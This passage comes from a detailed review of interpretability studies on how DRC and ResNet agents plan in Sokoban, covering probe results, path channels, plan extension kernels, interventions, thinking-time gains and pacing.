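h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

It also sets the scores of the other answers to zero. On average, this sent the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many failures seemed to occur when the new direction would have got the box stuck, so Taufeeque and colleagues also calculated a "best-case" effect, counting a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The best-case effect was 82.5%.

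The higher figure doesn't by itself show that the network was rejecting bad pushes, because three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The average effect is still large for levels this difficult, and much larger than the 7.1% for the player's direction. The network's plan seems to be mainly about the boxes, with the player's path following from it. When the researchers stopped steering the network toward a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and switched to it.

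### Channels that store future moves

Probes show where the network represents a plan, but not how it produces one. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual channels and the weights between them. The paper examined all 96 output channels of the replication's DRC(3,3), 32 in each layer.

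Twenty of these channels each represent pushing a box in one direction. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right, though in some channels a strongly negative value means this instead. Ten more channels do the same for the player's moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the *path channels*.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channel holds the earlier push and the long-term channel holds the later one, which moves into a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

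Editing these channels directly redirected the boxes in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% achieved with the probe. For the player's moves, the success rate rose from 20.7% with the probe to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan, so editing along a probe's weights changes channels that don't matter.

Researchers also tested whether the path channels carry the plan from step to step. They replaced the channels' contents with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. This reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

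### How a path grows and disappears

The kernels that process the picture start fragments of a plan by placing activation near boxes, targets and the player. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these fragments. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the box would land, and a backward kernel activates it at the square to the left, from which the box would have to come. Weaker kernels connect different directions, so a path can turn.

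These kernels encode how each push moves a box, which is part of what a simulator of the game would need, although nobody trained the network to predict this.

Paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. Suppose a box is in the top-left corner of an open 4×4 area and the target (`T`) is in the bottom-right corner. This simplified version extends each path by one square per tick and leaves out the weaker turning kernels. `>` and `v` are planned pushes to the right and down, and `+` marks the box's square while both directions are active:

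```
tick 1       tick 2       tick 3       later

+ . . .      + > . .      + > > v      v . . .
. . . .      v . . v      v . . v      v . . .
. . . v      . . . v      v . . v      v . . .
. . > T      . > > T      > > > T      > > > T
```

At tick 1, the network represents both possible push directions at the box's square and the final pushes at the squares next to the target. By tick 3, these fragments have joined into two complete routes of six pushes each. Building the routes from only one end would have taken six ticks.

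The box can take only one route, and a *winner-takes-all* mechanism selects it. At each square, short-term path channels for different directions suppress each other, and each one strengthens itself. If "down" starts slightly stronger than "right" on the box's square, it weakens "right", which then suppresses "down" less, and the gap widens until only "down" remains. The extension kernels spread this result along the paths, so the chosen route becomes stable and the other fades.

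Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in the real network on a level with two equally good routes of this shape. Both routes were visible by the second tick. At the sixth tick, the last before its second move, the network settled on "down" at the box's square because the "down" channel strengthens itself slightly more than the "right" channel. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

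When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative activation. The extension kernels carry this back along the path, just as they carry positive activation, and the path disappears. In one 20×20 level, a path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because the kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning. It then turned, hit a wall and weakened all the way back to the junction, where the other branch took over and led to the solution.

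To check this explanation, the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive. The path no longer retreated, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then applied the same change to cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative activation in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

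### What each layer contributes

Every layer holds some of the plan, so the layers aren't separate stages that each do one job. Still, counting the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled shows a rough division of labour:

| Channels for | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moves | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Player moves | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Several directions combined | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 2 | 4 | 2 |
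| The next action | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 11 | 8 | 2 |

The box routes are concentrated in the first two layers. The second layer has the most channels for the player's moves, and at least one of them copies a box route, shifted by one square to where the player must stand to push. The player's channels have their own extension kernels, which find paths to the boxes. Only the third layer has channels for the next action. Four of them pick out the move at the player's square, and the other four spread this result across the whole board for the output network to read.

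Planning is also faster when several layers hold routes, because a path can grow in one layer and then again in the next within the same tick. On the 20×20 level, paths soon extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target. The paper's text gives the time as four steps, but the figure it refers to shows the fourth tick, which better fits the paper's statement elsewhere that paths grow by a few moves per tick.

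Layers and ticks both lengthen paths, but layers also provide separate channels for different directions, time spans and stages of turning a plan into an action. A one-layer network would have to fit all of this into 32 channels.

Bush and colleagues found hints of a further difference between the layers in levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor. Their agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps. Adding a vector to the second layer that represented the player entering the corridor often let the agent solve the level, but a vector for pushing the box out of the way worked no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box vector was much more effective than the player vector. They suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans for the player and the box, either within the second layer or between the second and third. This is plausible, but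 they tested a different network from the one in the table, and nobody has found the weights that would detect these conflicts.

### What remains unexplained

The account of path channels is incomplete in ways that matter for difficult levels. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and returns to the first to save steps, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the network's route for no apparent reason. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning, and some of them seem to matter more on harder levels.

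Averaged over many channels, the kernels show a clear pattern of extending paths in the right direction, but most of the individual kernels for pushing boxes down don't match it. The average pattern is probably not specific to one training run, because four more DRC(3,3) networks developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of these networks also showed the winner-takes-all pattern.

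### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues say the network's planning resembles a parallel bidirectional search, with the network extending several paths at once from both boxes and targets. They also argue that it evaluates its plans. In some of their examples, the agent first plans to push a box through a corridor that it couldn't get through, then replaces this with a longer route. In others, it plans to push two boxes to the same target, then sends one elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it used the shortcut in three out of five.

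These examples are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular behaviours. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their agent kept putting two boxes on the same target in turn, removing one to make room for the other. Such failures are rare, but they show that the network doesn't always resolve conflicts between its plans.

In that study, Taufeeque and colleagues had two main reasons for their low-confidence conclusion that the DRC(3,3) doesn't compare candidate plans by value:

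- They couldn't find separate values for competing plans. A probe that read a whole layer could recover the critic's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but it was probably just counting the squares that the player would visit.
- The number of thinking steps that a level needed was only weakly related to the number of positions that A* had to examine.

The comparison with A* is weak evidence against search in general. A* examines positions one at a time, while a DRC can extend many paths at once. The DRC's thinking time should therefore depend more on the length of the paths than on their number, which is consistent with the corridor test.

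The later work likely explains the failure to find values. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the strength of a path's activation acts as its value. Targets strengthen a path, walls weaken it, and the network follows the stronger direction. This strength isn't an estimate of reward, so a probe for expected reward would miss it. The network also represents competing routes at the same time, which the 2024 study had found no evidence of.

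The network normally prefers short routes because they connect first, not because it compares their lengths. In one experiment, the researchers set the network's starting memory so that a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 squares each had two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route, even though each extra step reduces the reward, because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

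Taufeeque and colleagues use the word "search" more carefully in the final paper than in the first version, where they compared the network's mechanisms to parts of classic bidirectional search. In the abstract published at ICLR 2026, they call what the network does a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm".

The DRC(3,3) meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning because it forms routes, drops some that won't work and acts on the rest. It may also meet the stricter definition of search, depending on what counts as evaluating a plan. It generates alternative routes and chooses between them, so the 2024 conclusion now looks too negative. But the network compares directions at individual squares and largely treats each box separately. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions for all four boxes.

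The current explanation is hardest to apply to routes that are free of walls but still impossible, for example because the player can't get behind the box to push it. Bush and colleagues' agent dropped several such routes, and negative activation from walls doesn't obviously explain how. Knowing how would help settle whether the network predicts the consequences of a plan or has learned separate rules for recognizing bad pushes.

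## Plans inside deeper, shallower and feedforward networks

A probe can read a plan from DRC(3,3)'s activations, but this doesn't show that a network needs three layers and three ticks to form one. Researchers have run some of the tests used on DRC(3,3) on DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1), DRC(1,1) and two ResNets, which keep no memory between environment steps. The tests check whether a probe can read a plan from the activations, whether the plan improves with more computation, and whether changing the plan changes what the agent does.

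Bush and colleagues tested three of these networks and Taufeeque and colleagues tested the other two, but neither group examined them as closely as its DRC(3,3). The tests also differ from each other:

| Network | Study | Training steps | Levels used for probing | Numbers read per square | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | Unfiltered | 32 | Probe vectors |
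| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | Unfiltered | 32, from one layer at a time | Probe vectors × 4 |
| 24-block ResNet | Bush and colleagues | 250 million | Unfiltered | 32, from one block at a time | Probe vectors × 4 |
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | Medium | 64 | None reported |
| Nine-section ResNet | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | Medium | 1,024, from all sections together | None reported |

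Bush and colleagues trained the probes for DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) on 500 episodes, against 3,000 for DRC(3,3). That is probably enough, because a probe that maps 32 numbers to one of five classes has only 160 weights. The agents' own shorter training could matter more, since both had less than half the training of the group's DRC(3,3).

Comparing F1 scores between the two studies is riskier. Bush and colleagues report macro F1, while Taufeeque and colleagues pool the predictions for all five answers into a single count. Each probe also predicts its own agent's moves, including those that make the level unsolvable. A probe could therefore score higher on a weak but predictable agent than on a strong agent that often revises its plan.

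### Where a probe can read a plan

DRC(1,9) has one layer, so its plan shares 32 channels with everything else the recurrent part computes. Probes could still read both the boxes' routes and the player's routes from that layer, and they did much better than probes given only the picture. Probes that read the surrounding 3×3 patch did little better than probes that read a single square, so most of the information about a square is at the matching position in the network's memory, as in DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues published this network's scores as charts, without listing the values.

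In DRC(9,1), the probes reliably found the boxes' routes only in layers 6, 7 and 8, and the player's routes only in layers 8 and 9. The researchers counted a layer only if single-square probes did much better there than on the input picture, and 3×3 probes did little better than single-square ones. The first five layers may still contain information about future pushes, but spread over neighbouring squares or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

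So the boxes' routes come first and the player's routes come later. The 24-block ResNet shows a similar order. Each of its blocks computes:

```
y = norm( conv( x ) )
y = norm( conv( relu(y) ) )
x = relu( x + y )
```

Here `norm` is layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard average and spread. All the blocks have 32 channels, and none pools or shrinks the board. The probes for the boxes' routes became more accurate up to about block 10 and then got worse. The probes for the player's routes kept improving until about block 16.

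Bush and colleagues suggest that the ResNet first works out how to move the boxes and then how the player must move. That order suits the game, because the player's path depends on which side of each box it has to push from. DRC(3,3) has a weaker version of the same pattern, with most of its box channels in the first two layers and its next-action channels only in the third. Three networks with different designs therefore seem to order the work in roughly the same way. DRC(1,9) can't spread these stages over several layers, so if it uses the same order, it must do so over successive ticks.

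The decline after block 16 also makes sense because a ResNet has no memory to carry a plan to the next step. By the last block, it needs only enough information to choose one move and estimate the future reward. A DRC can reuse its plan, which may be why the top layers of DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) still contain readable routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a box-direction probe on the nine-section ResNet, which had solved fewer levels than DRC(3,3) in the replication. The probe's training data came from the network's activations on 1,000 medium levels, 59.9% of which the network solved. The probe reached an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3) on hard levels. It predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, compared with over 90% for DRC(3,3).

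That similarity is partly due to the size of the probe. It reads the output of both ReLUs in every section, and two sections have 32 channels while seven have 64:

2 × (2 × 32 + 7 × 64) = 1,024 numbers per square

The probe for DRC(3,3) has 192 inputs. When the researchers trained a separate probe on each layer of the ResNet, the score rose through the first four layers and reached only 63.9%. They infer that different layers probably compute different parts of the plan. Alternatively, no layer may contain much of a finished plan, and the large probe may compute part of it by combining many partial clues. Training the same probe on a ResNet with random weights would help distinguish these explanations, since the random network's activations would also contain plenty of information about the surrounding board.

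The evidence for a plan in DRC(1,1) is weaker, and the paper reports two different F1 scores for the box-direction probe. The text gives 72.3% on medium validation levels, while a figure caption gives 60%, compared with 84% for DRC(3,3). The 72.3% may be a copying error, because the player-direction probe on DRC(3,3) has the same score. The two scores could also cover different parts of the episode, since including the first few steps, when the plan is still forming, would lower the score. Either way, DRC(1,1) scores about 12 to 24 points below DRC(3,3).

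The probe on DRC(1,1) predicted the next few box moves well but did worse on distant ones. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is limited to short-term planning. However, DRC(1,1) has one layer, so the probe had only 64 numbers per square to read, which may explain part of the gap in F1.

### How the plans improve

Five thinking steps give DRC(1,9) 45 extra ticks before its first move. Bush and colleagues read its plan after each of those ticks and found that it predicted the agent's later behaviour more and more accurately. The eighth layer of DRC(9,1) showed the same improvement over five ticks. Both networks apply a layer 45 times during the five steps, as does DRC(3,3) in its 15 ticks, so the number of ticks alone is a poor measure of how much computation went into a plan.

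Bush and colleagues compared the three networks over the first 12 steps of the same levels. DRC(9,1) took more environment steps to form a plan than the other two, even though all three make nine layer applications per step.

A rough calculation suggests why. In DRC(3,3), kernels extend a route by about one square each time a layer that holds routes runs, working from the box and the target at once. Suppose that the other DRCs do the same in every layer where probes can read the boxes' routes, and that a route is 18 pushes long:

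| | Layers with readable box routes | Runs of each layer per step | Squares added at each end per step | Steps to join the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| DRC(9,1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

On this account, DRC(9,1) is slower because six of its nine layers don't extend readable routes. The calculation is optimistic, since even DRC(3,3) seems to extend its routes by fewer than nine squares per step, and turns and walls slow this further. It also depends on the other networks having learned the same method, but Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) looked for extension kernels only in DRC(3,3) networks.

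DRC(9,1) plans more slowly than DRC(1,9) but solved more levels after the same amount of training, so the speed at which routes grow can't be the main thing holding DRC(1,9) back. The additional layers in DRC(9,1) might help it choose between routes or work out how pushing one box affects another, but nobody has tested this.

DRC(1,1) also improves its plan during thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the plan's length by adding up the lengths of the connected chains of predicted pushes that start at the boxes. They also counted the squares for which the probe predicted any push. Both measures and the F1 score increased with thinking time. In five steps, DRC(1,1) applies a layer only five times, compared with 45 times for DRC(3,3), which could explain much of DRC(1,1)'s difficulty with distant moves.

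A ResNet can't improve its plan in this way, because its activations stay the same if the picture does, however many thinking steps it gets. The picture changes during normal play, but the nine-section ResNet's plans still didn't become more accurate over successive steps. The network forms each plan in a single pass through its layers, then has to build the next one from scratch.

Bush and colleagues visualized this process in the 24-block ResNet by reading its plan for the boxes after each of the first ten blocks, on the opening step of four levels. In two levels, the network had a successful plan by the tenth block. In one of these, the plan in the early blocks took both left-hand boxes to the same target. One of those boxes could reach only that target, and in later blocks the plan took the other box to a target further away. Routes also seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards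 from targets, as in DRC(3,3).

In the remaining two levels, the plan was still wrong at block 10. Later blocks could have corrected it, but the probes for the boxes' routes were already at their most accurate around that point. Four levels are too few to tell how often this happens, and Bush and colleagues call the ResNet evidence "preliminary" in both their paper and their slides.

Rebuilding the plan at every step could make an agent waver between two equally good routes. Memory doesn't always prevent this. On a custom level with two such routes, the replication's DRC(3,3) went right for three steps, returned to the start and then went left.

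### Changing the plan

To test whether the agents use these plans, Bush and colleagues repeated their interventions on levels with a short route and a long one. They designed 25 levels for the player's route and 25 for a box's route, then rotated and reflected each to make 200 of each type. Each set of 200 therefore contains only 25 distinct designs.

In DRC(1,9), changing the player's route worked very well. Changing a box's route worked somewhat less often, but still much more often than adding random vectors. DRC(3,3) showed the same difference between player and box, so having only one layer doesn't explain it. Because DRC(1,9) has only one layer to edit, there are fewer places in the network where an untouched copy of the old plan could remain.

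DRC(9,1) needed a stronger push. The researchers multiplied the probe vectors by four before adding them to the cell state:

g′ = g + 4w

In the earlier two-number example, adding the "down" vector once raised the probe's score for "down" to 3.8. Adding it four times would raise the score to 15.8. A change that large might push the activations well outside their normal range, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that very strong interventions could make their own agent act randomly. But an agent acting randomly would rarely solve a level by the intended route, and Bush and colleagues compared the results with random vectors of similar length. So the results are still good evidence that the plan matters, but we can't use the success rates to rank DRC(9,1) against DRC(1,9) or DRC(3,3).

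Interventions on DRC(9,1) generally worked best in the layers where the probes were most accurate. The clear exception was changing a box's route, which was much more effective in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that layers 6 to 8 all represent the route but only layer 6 changes it. If so, layer 8 mostly contains a copy, and the original would overwrite any edit to it at the next step. Interventions on the player's route became more effective in later layers, where the network may be working out how to carry out the pushes.

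In DRC(3,3), too, the best layer for reading a box's route with a probe was not the best layer for changing that route. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to where a network makes its decisions.

Interventions on the 24-block ResNet also needed vectors four times their normal size. Changing the player's route and changing a box's route were both very successful in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks. In those later blocks, changing the player's route worked better than changing a box's route, which fits the idea that the network settles the pushes first. Bush and colleagues suggest that the ResNet forms an initial plan in its lowest layers and then refines it, which would make the early plan especially easy to change.

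The interventions in the first block may have succeeded for a less interesting reason. Part of each intervention adds the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route. The answer for wall squares is always "never", because the player can't step onto them and no box can leave them. After only one block, the activations probably describe what is on and around a square more than any plan, so the "never" vector may largely mean "wall". Adding it four times over could have the same effect as placing a wall across the short route, which would make the network search for another route.

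A DRC is less open to this problem because every layer application receives the encoded board directly, including accurate information about the short route, whereas the later blocks of a ResNet all have to work from the edited activations. Finding a way round an imaginary wall would still be impressive, but it wouldn't show that the plan the probe reads controls the agent's moves. Comparing the "never" vector with one for a wall, or adding only the vector that points into the long route, would help settle this.

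The ResNet also has no memory to carry an intervention from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues reapplied the "never" vectors at every step, but stopped adding the direction once the player or box had started along the long route. A DRC can keep the changed plan in memory and continue to act on it, but any lasting effect in the ResNet has to come from the repeated "never" vectors or from the new position on the board.

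Taufeeque and colleagues say that their finding of a causally represented plan also holds for DRC(1,1) and the nine-section ResNet. They report no interventions on either network, which they would need to show causation, so their evidence supports only the weaker claim that a plan can be read from each network. I expect interventions would work on DRC(1,1) because they work on DRC(1,9), which has the same recurrent design.

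### Ticks, memory or neither

Both ResNets contain readable plans, so a network can have a plan without memory or repeated ticks. Long plans don't seem to require them either, because the nine-section ResNet can predict pushes 50 steps ahead after a single pass. DRC(1,1) has memory but does poorly on distant moves. The nine-section ResNet applies 27 convolutions before each move, while DRC(1,1) runs its recurrent layer once, so plan length probably depends more on the amount of sequential computation than on memory.

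Improving a plan while the board stays the same requires memory, but one tick per step is enough, since the plans in both DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,1) improve during thinking steps.

Extra ticks mainly seem to give a shallow network time to build a longer plan before it moves. Comparing DRC(1,1) with DRC(1,9), which differ only in ticks, would test this directly. The published results don't allow that comparison because different groups tested the two networks with different probes, and Bush and colleagues don't report how many moves ahead they could read the plan in DRC(1,9).

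The interventions on DRC(9,1) show that a network can act on its plan without extra ticks. Whether it can do so without memory is less certain, because the only direct evidence comes from the 24-block ResNet.

It is also unclear how much the other DRCs rely on plans from earlier steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the routes DRC(3,3) carried over in memory, its solve rate fell sharply. If the rough calculation above is right, DRC(9,1) can rebuild only about three squares of a route from each end before it has to move. The same test should then reduce its solve rate more than it reduced DRC(3,3)'s, while DRC(1,9) should recover more easily.

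## Which networks gain from extra thinking time, and how early in training

Researchers have found readable plans in every DRC they have probed, but a network that has a plan does not necessarily solve more levels when given extra time to think. Researchers test the effect of extra time by adding thinking steps, which make the agent wait before its first move. The published tests measure the wait in steps, which makes networks hard to compare, because a DRC(3,3) performs nine times as many layer applications per step as a DRC(1,1).

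### From thinking steps to computation

A thinking step runs all D layers N times, so k thinking steps add:

layer applications = k × D × N

For five thinking steps, this gives:

| | Extra ticks | Extra layer applications | Total applications before the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| DRC(3,3) | 15 | 45 | 54 |
| DRC(1,9) | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| DRC(9,1) | 5 | 45 | 54 |

The last column includes the step in which the agent chooses its first move, so five thinking steps multiply the computation before that move by six in every DRC. Even then, DRC(1,1) makes only six applications, fewer than the nine that DRC(3,3) makes with no thinking steps. DRC(1,1) would need eight thinking steps to make nine applications, and 53 to match a DRC(3,3) that has had five.

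If the amount of computation were all that mattered, thinking steps should help the three larger networks about equally.

### Gains on medium levels

In 2019, Guez and colleagues tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten thinking steps. DRC networks gained about 5%, while a flat LSTM didn't improve.

The number of layer applications can't fully explain why the flat network, an LSTM(1,1), didn't improve with ten thinking steps. A DRC(1,1) also applies its single layer ten times in those steps, and it does improve. A flat layer does far less arithmetic per application, which may be part of the reason. Guez and colleagues also don't state how many medium levels the LSTM solved without thinking steps. If it solved very few, it may have had no useful plan to improve.

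Garriga-Alonso and colleagues made the most precise measurement in their replication, testing a DRC(3,3) on all 50,000 medium validation levels with up to 16 thinking steps. Its solve rate rose from 76.6% to a peak of 81.3% at six steps, which removed about a fifth of its failures. For comparison, the second billion steps of training had raised the solve rate by 6.2 points.

Extra thinking time also made the agent do worse on some levels. With six thinking steps, it solved 6.87% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.23% that it had previously solved, so it lost about one level for every three it gained. It finished with a higher score on another 19% of levels, usually because it took a shorter route, and with a lower score on 5%.

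The losses may occur because the network rarely sees the same picture many times in a row during training, so a long wait could put its memory into an unfamiliar state. On one level from an online collection, the DRC(3,3) succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more. But another level required at least 32 steps, and a third required 128.

The gain averages five points, but it also varies widely between levels. On levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor, the DRC(3,3) that Bush and colleagues trained solved none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

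The same group reported gains for DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), each from a single agent. The table compares them with the other published results:

| Network | Study | Training steps | Thinking steps | Gain on medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC networks | Guez and colleagues | – | Up to 10 | About 5 points |
| Flat LSTM(1,1) | Guez and colleagues | – | Up to 10 | None |
| DRC(3,3) | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | 2 billion | 6 | 4.7 points |
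| DRC(1,1) | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | 2 billion | Best number tried | Positive, no figure given |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 5 | 5.3 points |
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 5 | 0.8 points |

The figure for DRC(9,1) doesn't show that it benefits more from extra thinking time than DRC(3,3). In the replication, the benefit on medium levels shrank slowly after early training, so DRC(3,3) probably gained more than 4.7 points at the same point in training as the DRC(9,1).

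### How much a gain of 0.8 points shows

Bush and colleagues used 1,000 medium levels to test thinking time in their DRC(3,3). If they used the same number for DRC(1,9), a gain of 0.8 percentage points means eight more levels solved.

Whether eight levels could be luck depends on how many results changed in each direction. If the agent gains some levels and loses others, then:

net gain = levels gained − levels lost

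typical chance variation ≈ √(levels gained + levels lost)

In the replicated DRC(3,3), six thinking steps changed the result on about 9% of levels, or 91 in 1,000. If results changed at the same rate in the other networks, chance would typically shift the net gain by nine or ten levels. DRC(1,9)'s net gain of eight would then mean very little, while DRC(9,1)'s gain of 53 would still be far too large to be luck. But if DRC(1,9) had gained nine levels and lost only one, chance would typically shift its net gain by about three levels, and the improvement would look real.

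It is also unclear whether the 0.8 points is a net gain. When Bush and colleagues followed DRC(3,3) through training, they counted the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps and didn't subtract those it solved only without them. Almost any disturbance to a network's memory would turn a few failures into successes, so this count can be positive even if thinking time doesn't help. If they counted the same way for DRC(1,9), its net gain could be zero or negative.

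The result from this one agent is too weak to show that DRC(1,9) networks benefit from thinking time. It is stronger evidence that 45 extra layer applications don't guarantee a large benefit, because the two agents differ by about 45 levels, which is unlikely to be chance. Another pair of training runs might still give a different gap.

The gap may be partly because DRC(9,1) seems to build its routes more slowly, so it more often has to move before they are complete. Thinking steps would give it time to finish them. DRC(1,9) may already have complete routes by its first move and fail for other reasons, such as choosing the wrong target for a box. This can't be the full explanation, though, because DRC(3,3) also builds routes quickly and still gains almost five points.

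The plan that probes decoded from DRC(1,9) became more accurate during its thinking steps, but the agent solved hardly any more levels. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from the network settling on a plan, good or bad.

### What thinking time changes

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a medium level in which the DRC(3,3) starts by moving a nearby box one square. It then deals with a second box, after which it can no longer get a third to its target. After six thinking steps, it instead pushes the second box first and solves the level.

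To see whether this was typical, they looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, and recorded when each box reached a target. With thinking time, the first three boxes arrived later and the fourth arrived earlier. They suggest that without thinking time, the agent carries out a greedy solution for some of the boxes before it has worked out the rest.

The delay for the first three boxes supports this explanation, but the result for the fourth is hard to interpret because it depends on unusual episodes. The agent failed all these levels without thinking steps, so it could only have put a fourth box on a target after pushing another off one.

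DRC(1,1) shows the same delay for the first three boxes, but thinking time doesn't seem to extend its range as it does for DRC(3,3). The researchers grouped levels by the number of thinking steps each network needed to solve them, then averaged the optimal solution lengths in each group. Levels that needed more thinking had longer solutions for DRC(3,3), while the average length stayed about the same for DRC(1,1).

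This suggests that extra time helps DRC(1,1) repair plans of a length it can already handle, but doesn't help it make longer ones. This may be partly because it does too little computation. Even with 16 thinking steps, DRC(1,1) has applied its layer only 17 times by its first move, one fewer than the number of layer applications DRC(3,3) makes with a single thinking step. A test with 50 or more thinking steps would show whether DRC(1,1) needs more time or whether its one layer can't maintain a long route.

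### Pacing

Agents sometimes create their own thinking time by walking in a circle without touching a box, which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call *pacing*. In one level, the replicated DRC(3,3) walked back and forth across the board several times before its first push. When given six thinking steps, it went straight to the first box and then played the same solution.

A cycle here is a series of moves that returns the game to an earlier state. DRC(3,3) made 13,702 separate cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps of an episode, when the plan is least complete. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. In DRC(1,1), which also paces at the start of levels, thinking steps removed about 60%.

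The researchers interpret the lower figure as a sign that more of DRC(1,1)'s cycles are accidental. But a thinking step gives DRC(1,1) only a ninth as many layer applications, so the agent might still need to pace after the thinking steps end. Both explanations are consistent with the two percentages.

In a further test, the researchers replaced each of DRC(3,3)'s cycles with the same number of thinking steps. If the agent had walked in a circle for four steps, for example, they made it wait for four steps instead. In 82% of cases, the agent did not begin a new cycle within the same number of steps afterwards. In at least 60% of levels, it then played for at least 30 steps (the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels) exactly as it had after the original cycle.

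In their summary for FAR.AI, Taufeeque and colleagues say this confirms that the network uses cycles to formulate a plan. The test shows that the walking was usually unnecessary and that the agent needed only the time, but not that the agent walks in order to gain time. An agent that sets off towards one box, changes its plan and turns back would also complete a cycle, and waiting would remove that cycle too.

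In the later version of the replication, the accuracy of the box-direction probe rose by 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 points at similar times in levels without a cycle. The network's plan therefore improves during pacing, although levels with cycles may also start with worse plans that have more room to improve. Another probe, trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, had an F1 score of only 31%, against 12.8% for always predicting a cycle, so the network doesn't seem to clearly represent whether it is pacing.

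Training could still have reinforced pacing without any such record if pacing increased the agent's total reward. In the replication, every step subtracts 0.1 points and reduces the value of later rewards by 3%. By a rough calculation for a 30-step solution, four steps of pacing lose about 0.7 points, and solving the level is worth about six points more than failing. Pacing therefore increases reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Six thinking steps raise it by less than five percentage points on average, so an agent that paced on every level would lose reward. It should pace only when it would otherwise be likely to fail.

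This fits the researchers' guess that the network gets better at pacing only when it needs to as training continues. It would also help explain why forced thinking steps become less useful on medium levels later in training. Counting cycles at different checkpoints would test the idea.

A ResNet has no memory, so it can't benefit from pacing. If it always takes the most likely move, returning to an earlier position will make it repeat the same loop until time runs out.

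### When the gains appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their DRC(3,3) every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they gave the agent five thinking steps and measured how many additional medium levels it solved out of 1,000. They also trained new probes at each checkpoint, because the probes' correct answers depend on how the agent plays, which changes during training.

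During this period, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time as its plans became readable by probes. Checkpoints with more accurate probes tended to solve more additional levels when given that time, whichever layer the probes read. By 50 million steps, probe accuracy had made most of its improvement but was still somewhat lower than in the finished agent. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent reliably benefits from extra time only once its plans are sufficiently well formed.

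That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than 50 checkpoints might suggest, because they all come from one training run and almost everything about an agent improves during its first 50 million steps. An agent that plays erratically is also hard to predict, so a probe will score badly on it whatever its network represents. And since the researchers didn't subtract the levels that the agent solved only without thinking time, their count of additional levels solved may have grown partly because the agent had become good enough for small changes to turn a failure into a success.

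A second comparison addresses some of these problems. At each checkpoint, Bush and colleagues measured how much the probe's accuracy rose between the first and fifteenth tick of the five thinking steps. This compares each checkpoint with itself, so an agent that is easier to predict doesn't automatically score higher. Checkpoints whose plans improved more during the thinking steps also gained more levels. This ties the benefit more closely to improvement in the plan, although it is still a correlation.

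In the replication, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tracked the net effect of thinking time, which is DRC(3,3)'s solve rate with eight thinking steps minus its solve rate with none. The effect was strong on medium levels by 70 million steps, 3.5% of the way through training. After that, it slowly weakened on medium levels but kept growing on hard ones. They suggest that medium levels had become easy enough for the network to need less thinking, while extra thinking still helped on hard levels.

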